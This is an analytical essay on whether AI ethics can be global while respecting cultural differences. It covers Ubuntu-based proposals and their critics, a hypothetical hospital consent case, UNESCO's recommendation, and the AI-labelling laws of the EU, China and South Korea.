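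They apply these principles to each stage of development. Communities help decide what a system is for, which data it should use and what counts as success. One example is a tool that advises on antibiotics, for which patients, doctors and pharmacists might agree that it should reduce unnecessary prescriptions without delaying treatment. After release, a committee representing everyone involved reviews the system regularly, and developers can restore an earlier version if an update makes it less accurate. The most distinctive proposal is collective consent, in which a community vets a system and each person also consents.

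Ubuntu has already influenced one global document, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which includes "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" among its values. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, reports that Ruttkamp-Bloem, a member of the expert group that drafted the recommendation, said this clause was meant to bring in Ubuntu and Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism. Six of the group's 24 members came from Africa. But the clause doesn't name Ubuntu, and Buddhists, Taoists and believers in Ubuntu can all accept it partly because it is so general.

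### Yilma's critique

Yilma agrees that Western ideas dominate AI ethics but doubts that Ubuntu can correct this, partly because its content is unclear. Gwagwa and colleagues list solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus among its ideals. Yilma finds these too generic and sees little evidence that solidarity or consensus is distinctively African. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed Ubuntu alongside "communitarian ethos", as if the two were separate, and alongside freedom from discrimination, which is a universal human right.

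Yilma also argues that Ubuntu gives developers little guidance. Engineers need to know what a value requires before they can design for it, and they can't work that out from "a person is a person through others". People have called Ubuntu an ideology, a doctrine and a philosophy, and have applied it to both reconciliation and business. Its meaning has varied between southern African societies and over time, and the saying became its standard description only in the early 1990s. Cities and industry have displaced much of the village life in which people practised it.

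Finally, Yilma denies that Ubuntu represents a continent of 55 countries. Thaddeus Metz, a leading scholar of African philosophy, defines African ethics in a way that leaves out the Arab north. Even South Africa's current constitution doesn't mention Ubuntu, though the interim constitution of 1993 did. Yilma cites research finding that Ubuntu played no significant role in the country's truth and reconciliation process, and also points to violence against African migrants there.

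To see whether African governments use Ubuntu, Yilma read the five national AI strategies available in English. Mauritius's 2018 strategy has no ethical framework and uses mainly Western countries as benchmarks. In 2023, Egypt added a charter whose five principles are standard in Western guidelines. Ghana planned to circulate guidelines from UNESCO and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and Rwanda promised practical guidelines of its own. Yilma thinks only Benin's strategy reflects Ubuntu, and only indirectly, through a list that includes "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity. Even that reading may be generous, because the four quoted terms are also headings of the UN's 2030 development agenda.

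Yilma overstates the absence of Ubuntu from continental policy. Yilma concludes that no national or continental initiative except Benin's strategy refers to Ubuntu, but earlier quotes the African Union's 2024 strategy, which says that future guidelines should respect "values such as Ubuntu". Yilma more fairly complains that the African Union's strategy never explains what such respect would involve.

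Gwagwa and colleagues had already responded to the point about Africa's diversity. They blame a "neoliberal divisive agenda" for people's insistence that Africa is not homogeneous, and argue that a collective identity has given people of African descent political strength. Such an agenda may explain why some people emphasize differences within Africa, but it doesn't show that Egyptians share Ubuntu.

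Ubuntu can be useful without being unique to Africa or shared across all of it, just as fairness is useful without being unique to Europe. Fairness was also vague until researchers and regulators turned it into tests that developers could run. Amugongo and colleagues have begun to do something similar for Ubuntu, which weakens the objection that it gives developers no guidance. But much of what they recommend, such as audits and designing systems with users, is already part of other approaches, so collective consent is the best evidence that Ubuntu would change what developers do.

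In April 2026, the South African government published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Why You Need to Engage and Comment on the Draft South Africa National AI Policy*, the draft "seeks to align with the African philosophy of Ubuntu" while fitting in with international frameworks. But the six guiding principles the commentary lists are the same as Microsoft's principles for responsible AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

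The minister withdrew the draft after 16 days, on 26 April, having confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). A new version is due before the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). Yilma's finding about national strategies therefore still largely holds, although the draft shows that some officials want to invoke Ubuntu.

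### An invented case: the hospital's records

Suppose a hospital wants to use the records of 50,000 patients to train a model that detects an inherited heart disease. A foreign company will build and sell the model. One patient's records also reveal something about her brothers' risk.

Someone who starts from individual rights would have the hospital explain the project to her and ask for her consent, though many privacy laws make exceptions for anonymized records. Her family and community could advise her but not decide for her. UNESCO's declaration on bioethics, which Jecker and Chung criticize as individualistic, says that a community's agreement can never replace a person's informed consent.

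A Confucian might want a doctor who knows the family to discuss the project with all of them, because the brothers have a stake in it and handing over a form at reception would be poor li. *How Does Confucianism Influence Health Behaviors, Health Outcomes and Medical Decisions?*, a review of research, describes the good of the whole family as the basis for all decisions in Confucian thought. It also reports that the local community can pressure caregivers to keep the family together, so a joint decision is not always made freely.

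Following Amugongo and colleagues, someone who reasons from Ubuntu would ask the woman for consent and let her control how others reuse her record. The community would also vet the project and help choose the data. Gwagwa and colleagues' concern with sharing benefits suggests a further condition, such as giving local clinics the finished model free or at a low price.

All three would forbid the hospital to hide the sale from its patients. The first would say that deception takes away the woman's choice, the second that it betrays a doctor's role, and the third that it damages the community's trust. They could also agree that the company must test the model on patients like those it will serve, and that somebody must answer for its mistakes. They come apart when the people involved disagree:

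| Conflict | Individual rights | Confucian family decision | Ubuntu with individual and collective consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The woman refuses, but her family agrees | Leave her record out | The family may prevail | Leave her record out |
| The woman agrees, but her family refuses | Use her record | Leave it out, or keep talking | Use it if the community has approved the project |
| The patients agree, but their community refuses | Go ahead | Depends on the families | Stop |

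The hospital could ask for everyone's consent, but then a brother or a village council could stop a woman from sharing her record even if she wanted to help others with her disease. How to share the benefits is easier to settle, since one country can require cheap access for local clinics while another lets the company set the price.

According to *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, the philosopher Ruiping Fan has proposed that universal standards cover only very basic rights, such as freedom from bodily harm and deception, and that each region develop its own bioethics for everything else. Every hospital would then have to tell patients the truth, while the family's authority could vary by region.

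Fan's proposal does little for a woman who refuses in a region where her family can overrule her. Communal arguments can weaken her position elsewhere too. South Africa's withdrawn draft described local personal data as a "public good", though it kept existing legal protections for the confidentiality of health data. But some people in all three traditions would support her. Confucians who think a person is more than her roles have a reason to respect her refusal, and Amugongo and colleagues want collective consent to add to her own, not replace it. A shared rule could therefore probably protect her right to refuse. Agreement that her consent alone is enough would be much harder to reach, because many Confucians would still want to hear from her family, and defenders of Ubuntu from her community.

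## Can principles be shared while each country implements them its own way?

A common proposal is that countries agree on principles and each chooses how to carry them out. A small example is a rule that protects a patient's right to refuse but lets each region decide how much say her family has. The fullest attempt to apply this approach to AI is the recommendation that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021.

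### What UNESCO asked of its members

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. It makes some specific requests: nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, humans should have the final say in life-and-death decisions, and governments should not give AI systems legal personality.

Other parts leave room for local choice. Governments should take account of "local customs and religious traditions", though human rights take precedence. Individuals and groups may define a good quality of life for themselves as long as the definition violates nobody's rights. When principles conflict, people should weigh them in context, and any limit on a human right must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate.

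On paper, then, human rights are a minimum standard above which countries may differ, but even the minimum is voluntary. The text recommends that states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis" and monitor their own progress "according to their specific conditions", with methods and advice from UNESCO. A government that conducts mass surveillance can endorse the recommendation and face no penalty.

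UNESCO's main tool for implementing the text is a readiness assessment, which examines a country's laws, skills, research, economy and infrastructure. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* (2023) reported that 50 countries were participating, and UNESCO (2025) reported that assessments were under way in more than 70. India's assessment, published in February 2026, drew on consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

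These figures measure participation and are weak evidence of compliance. The assessments mostly find that countries lack capacity. In Kenya, 17 percent of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44 percent in cities. In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages. Such findings are more useful for helping willing governments that lack the means to follow the recommendation than for identifying governments that could follow it but don't.

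The programme also depends heavily on donors. According to UNESCO, projects funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation cover 15 countries, those funded by Japan cover 24, and those funded by the European Commission cover 18. If no country is counted twice, that is 57 of the roughly 70 countries in the programme.

The United States never voted for the recommendation. It was not a UNESCO member in 2021 and attended the final negotiations as an observer, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. As of early December 2026, it is still a member.

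### One principle in three laws

Under the recommendation, companies should tell users when AI provides a service, and governments should make sure people can easily recognize when they are dealing with a machine. It doesn't specify how to label a picture or an article. China, South Korea and the EU's member countries all adopted it, and the three jurisdictions now have laws on labelling what AI produces.

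| | EU: AI Act, Article 50 | China: labelling measures of 2025 | South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted | 1 September 2025 | 22 January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |
| Visible notice | Deepfakes, and some published text on matters of public interest | Text, sound, images and video that could mislead the public | Output of generative AI, with a clear notice if it is hard to tell from reality |
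| Hidden, machine-readable mark | Required | Required in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a content number | The statute does not require one |
| Duties of people who post content | Only if they use AI professionally | Everyone must declare AI-generated content | None |
| Duties of online platforms | None in this article | Check files for hidden marks and flag suspected AI content | None in this article |

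In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the EU deadline for adding the machine-readable mark, but only for companies whose generators were already on the market.

Some of the differences are technical. The EU calls for a mark that software can detect and that survives ordinary handling as far as technology allows, while China prescribes particular metadata fields. Engineers can build a system that meets both requirements.

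Other differences reflect each law's purpose. The EU and South Korea mainly want to keep people from being fooled, and both relax the rule where a label would do little good. A film-maker in either place can disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the film. In the EU, a newspaper can leave the label off an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

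China's measures also aim to protect the public from deception, but they make content easier to trace. The hidden mark identifies the company that generated the file. A user may ask for a copy without a visible label, but the company must then make the user responsible for labelling it and keep, for at least six months, a record of who received it. That record helps the authorities find fraudsters, but it would equally help them find someone who made a satirical video about an official.

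Culture explains little of this pattern. South Korea also has a Confucian heritage, yet its law treats art almost the same way the EU's does. Different political systems are a more likely explanation, but three laws are too few to settle the question, and they aren't independent evidence because legislators read each other's drafts.

A company that sells an image generator in Paris, Shanghai and Seoul could put a detectable mark in every image, add the Chinese metadata fields, and show a visible label by default. It would have to tell its Korean users before they start that the product runs on generative AI, and it would be wise to remind professional customers in France that they must disclose any deepfakes they publish. One design could cover most of this, but the company would need a separate legal justification to keep the Chinese record of recipients for its users in France.

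In its text, UNESCO asks firms from countries with ethical standards for AI to respect those standards when they export to countries without any. This company would then label its images in Nairobi as well, even if Kenyan law didn't require it.

### Translation gaps

Laws show how governments interpret a shared principle, but people who work with AI may interpret it differently. Oguine and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in 10 countries and asked each to define five common values (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context". They use the term "translation gap" for the difference between the intended meaning of a global principle and how people in a particular place understand it.

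Experts described privacy as something families and communities hold together. One objected that privacy laws recognize only the individual. The experts saw transparency as a basis for trust. In one example, farmers became uneasy about sharing their data when they asked how an AI tool predicted rain and nobody could tell them. The experts understood fairness mainly as access and representation, so they considered a system unfair if people had no electricity to run it or if it didn't work in their language.

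The experts did not reject the global values, and two of their three readings are already in the UNESCO recommendation. It links transparency to trust, and its section on fairness calls for AI that is accessible to all, with respect for different languages. In these cases, the gap is more between what UNESCO recommends and what companies build than between global and local ethics. For example, a villager without internet access in Norway would make the same complaint about fairness as one in Ghana.

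Privacy is the better example of a real gap. The recommendation treats it mainly as a protection for individuals, although it also calls for respecting Indigenous peoples' control of their own data. A law that also gave communities rights would face the same conflicts as collective consent.

The study can't show how common these views are. The researchers identified 62 suitable people, of whom 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed interviews. They chose participants partly for convenience, and none was from East Asia. The study had no comparison group, so Swedish or American experts might also have linked transparency with trust. The question asked for cultural definitions, which probably encouraged people to emphasize cultural differences.

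The attributions are also uncertain. The participant table places one expert in Bangladesh, but that expert uses "we" when speaking of Māori culture. The themes are therefore safer to use than any claim about what Bangladeshis or New Zealanders think. Oguine and colleagues also say that the interviews don't represent whole cultures.

They conclude that communities should help govern AI, not merely advise on it. They argue that if local people cannot veto a project, a company may use their knowledge to improve its product without giving them any more control. This worry is reasonable, but it is unclear who should speak for a community, and governments are usually the first to claim that role.

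### Culture as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, Pak-Hang Wong (2020) warned that "malignant actors" could use respect for local culture to ignore important values or justify violating them. An official may claim that the local culture does not value privacy and that a surveillance system therefore violates nothing. Or the official may accept that privacy matters but claim that the culture gives more weight to something else, such as state intervention.

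The second claim is harder to answer, because pluralists agree that societies may rank values differently. A government may be right that its people prefer security to privacy, but it may also have made it unsafe for them to say otherwise.

A common response is to make human rights the minimum standard. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that human rights are clearer and more specific than ethical principles, are internationally accepted, and come with ways to hold governments to account. Many states are already bound by human rights treaties, but not by AI ethics guidelines. *Glocalization of bioethics* describes a similar proposal for medical research ethics, in which review boards from different countries could negotiate over values but could not go below a minimum based on human rights.

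Wong thought that supporters of applying human rights to AI had neglected culture. Human rights theorists have long debated how universal rights fit with different traditions, but these supporters mostly left that debate out. He argued that they need to consider cultural values for philosophical and practical reasons. The philosophical reason is that an account of universal rights is incomplete unless it explains what role, if any, culture should play. The practical reason is presumably that people are more likely to defend a right they recognize as their own.

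Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, makes a different objection, which would apply even if every culture accepted human rights. An AI that diagnoses disease may protect patients' right to life, but developing it requires data whose use may infringe their right to privacy. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes both rights but no method for weighing them against each other, and Canca argues that people need ethical reasoning to do this. She is right about the declaration, though courts do have ways to weigh rights, such as asking whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. The UNESCO text follows that approach when it requires limits on rights to be necessary and proportionate.

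Governments agree most firmly on the minimum when the abuses are gravest. According to Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), governments accused of arbitrary killing or slavery usually deny it and seldom defend it as part of their culture. Cultural arguments are more common about other rights, where countries often accept the same right but give it a different priority. Most disputes about AI and privacy are of this kind, so Wong's excuse is most tempting where agreement on the minimum is weaker.

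In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) takes up Wong's argument. He agrees that cultural difference shouldn't serve as an excuse, but he doubts that a list of rights is enough, because some cultures put more weight on the community than on individual rights. He also doesn't think appeals to dignity settle much, since people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

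Coeckelbergh prefers ethical pluralism. People from different cultures would use dialogue to look for a shared baseline, which could include human rights, and would allow "cultural flexibility in interpretation and implementation". Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he treats ethics as a kind of experiment in which societies try things and learn from each other, so the baseline would never be final.

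This is an attractive account of how moral agreement grows, but it doesn't stop Wong's malignant actor, who can join the dialogue and present the government's preferences as the nation's culture. An unfinished baseline also gives little protection to someone the police are watching now. Coeckelbergh doubts that open dialogue can succeed while nationalism is strong. His fallback is a Hobbesian contract, in which states accept a few minimal rules for AI because they fear conflict without them. Such a contract might restrain an arms race, but it gives a government much less reason to restrain its use of AI at home.

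### Telling variation from evasion

The philosopher James Rachels compared a people who ate their dead with a people who burned them, and pointed out that both were showing respect for the dead. If legitimate variation works like this, a government that claims to implement a shared principle in its own way should be able to explain how its policy serves that principle. But almost any government can produce an explanation, so there has to be some check on whether it is true.

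The best check on a local interpretation is whether the people it affects can contest it. They need to know the policy, be able to object without being punished, and take their objection to someone with the power to change the outcome. Part of this is already in the UNESCO recommendation, under which people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and put their case to a staff member who can correct it.

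The check matters because people within a culture disagree about its values. If a government says that its citizens value harmony above privacy, the citizens would know whether that is true. The claim is more credible if few of them dispute it when they are free to do so, but if they aren't free, their silence is not evidence for or against it.

At the hospital that lets families decide about medical records, the family's role is a local variation on consent as long as the woman who refuses can go to an ethics board and have her record removed. If nobody will hear her objection, the hospital is using "family values" to ignore her. The systems that recognize people's ethnicity, which China permits in the name of social stability, more clearly fail to allow objection, since a Uyghur in Xinjiang who publicly objected to them would risk detention.

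The labelling laws give a mixed result, because one part of a law can pass while another fails. A Korean film-maker who thinks a regulator has misread the exception for art can go to court. Someone in China can complain about a wrongly labelled video, but would find it much harder to challenge the state's use of the records behind it.

Western governments don't automatically uphold shared principles. The EU requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, but exempts systems that the law authorizes for detecting crime. There may be good reasons for the exemption, but a person who never learns that the police used such a system can't contest its use. A court or an independent regulator would have to do so on that person's behalf.

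The objection that the right to contest is a Western value is doubtful, since the Confucian minister who disagrees with the ruler contributes to harmony, and defenders of Ubuntu want communities to vet AI projects before they start. A more serious problem is that a formal right may be useless to someone who depends on the people she would have to challenge, such as a wife who can't afford to leave her husband's family. The test also takes time and local knowledge to apply. An outside body would have to examine actual complaints and their outcomes, which UNESCO's readiness assessments are not designed to do.

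### What governments agreed in 2026

In February 2026 India hosted the latest in a series of international AI summits. More than 80 countries and organizations endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China. A year earlier, at the Paris summit, the United States and Britain had refused to sign. The Delhi declaration was easier to accept partly because it concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI and its commitments are voluntary. But the head of the American delegation told the Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

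The UN General Assembly tried to build something more lasting in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's mandate includes human rights and making different national approaches compatible, but it covers only non-military uses. Its first meeting, planned for Geneva in July 2026, was to produce a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members.

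Shortly before the Geneva meeting, a UN panel proposed a shared framework for responsible AI (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026). In late November, the secretary-general was still urging countries to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

The United States has consistently been willing to endorse common aims if each government remains free to decide what they require. That probably suits many other governments too. The UNESCO recommendation also gives governments this freedom, but it makes human rights a limit on what they may do in the name of local conditions. The United States and China can both support a voluntary declaration about sharing the benefits of AI without settling who would enforce that limit.
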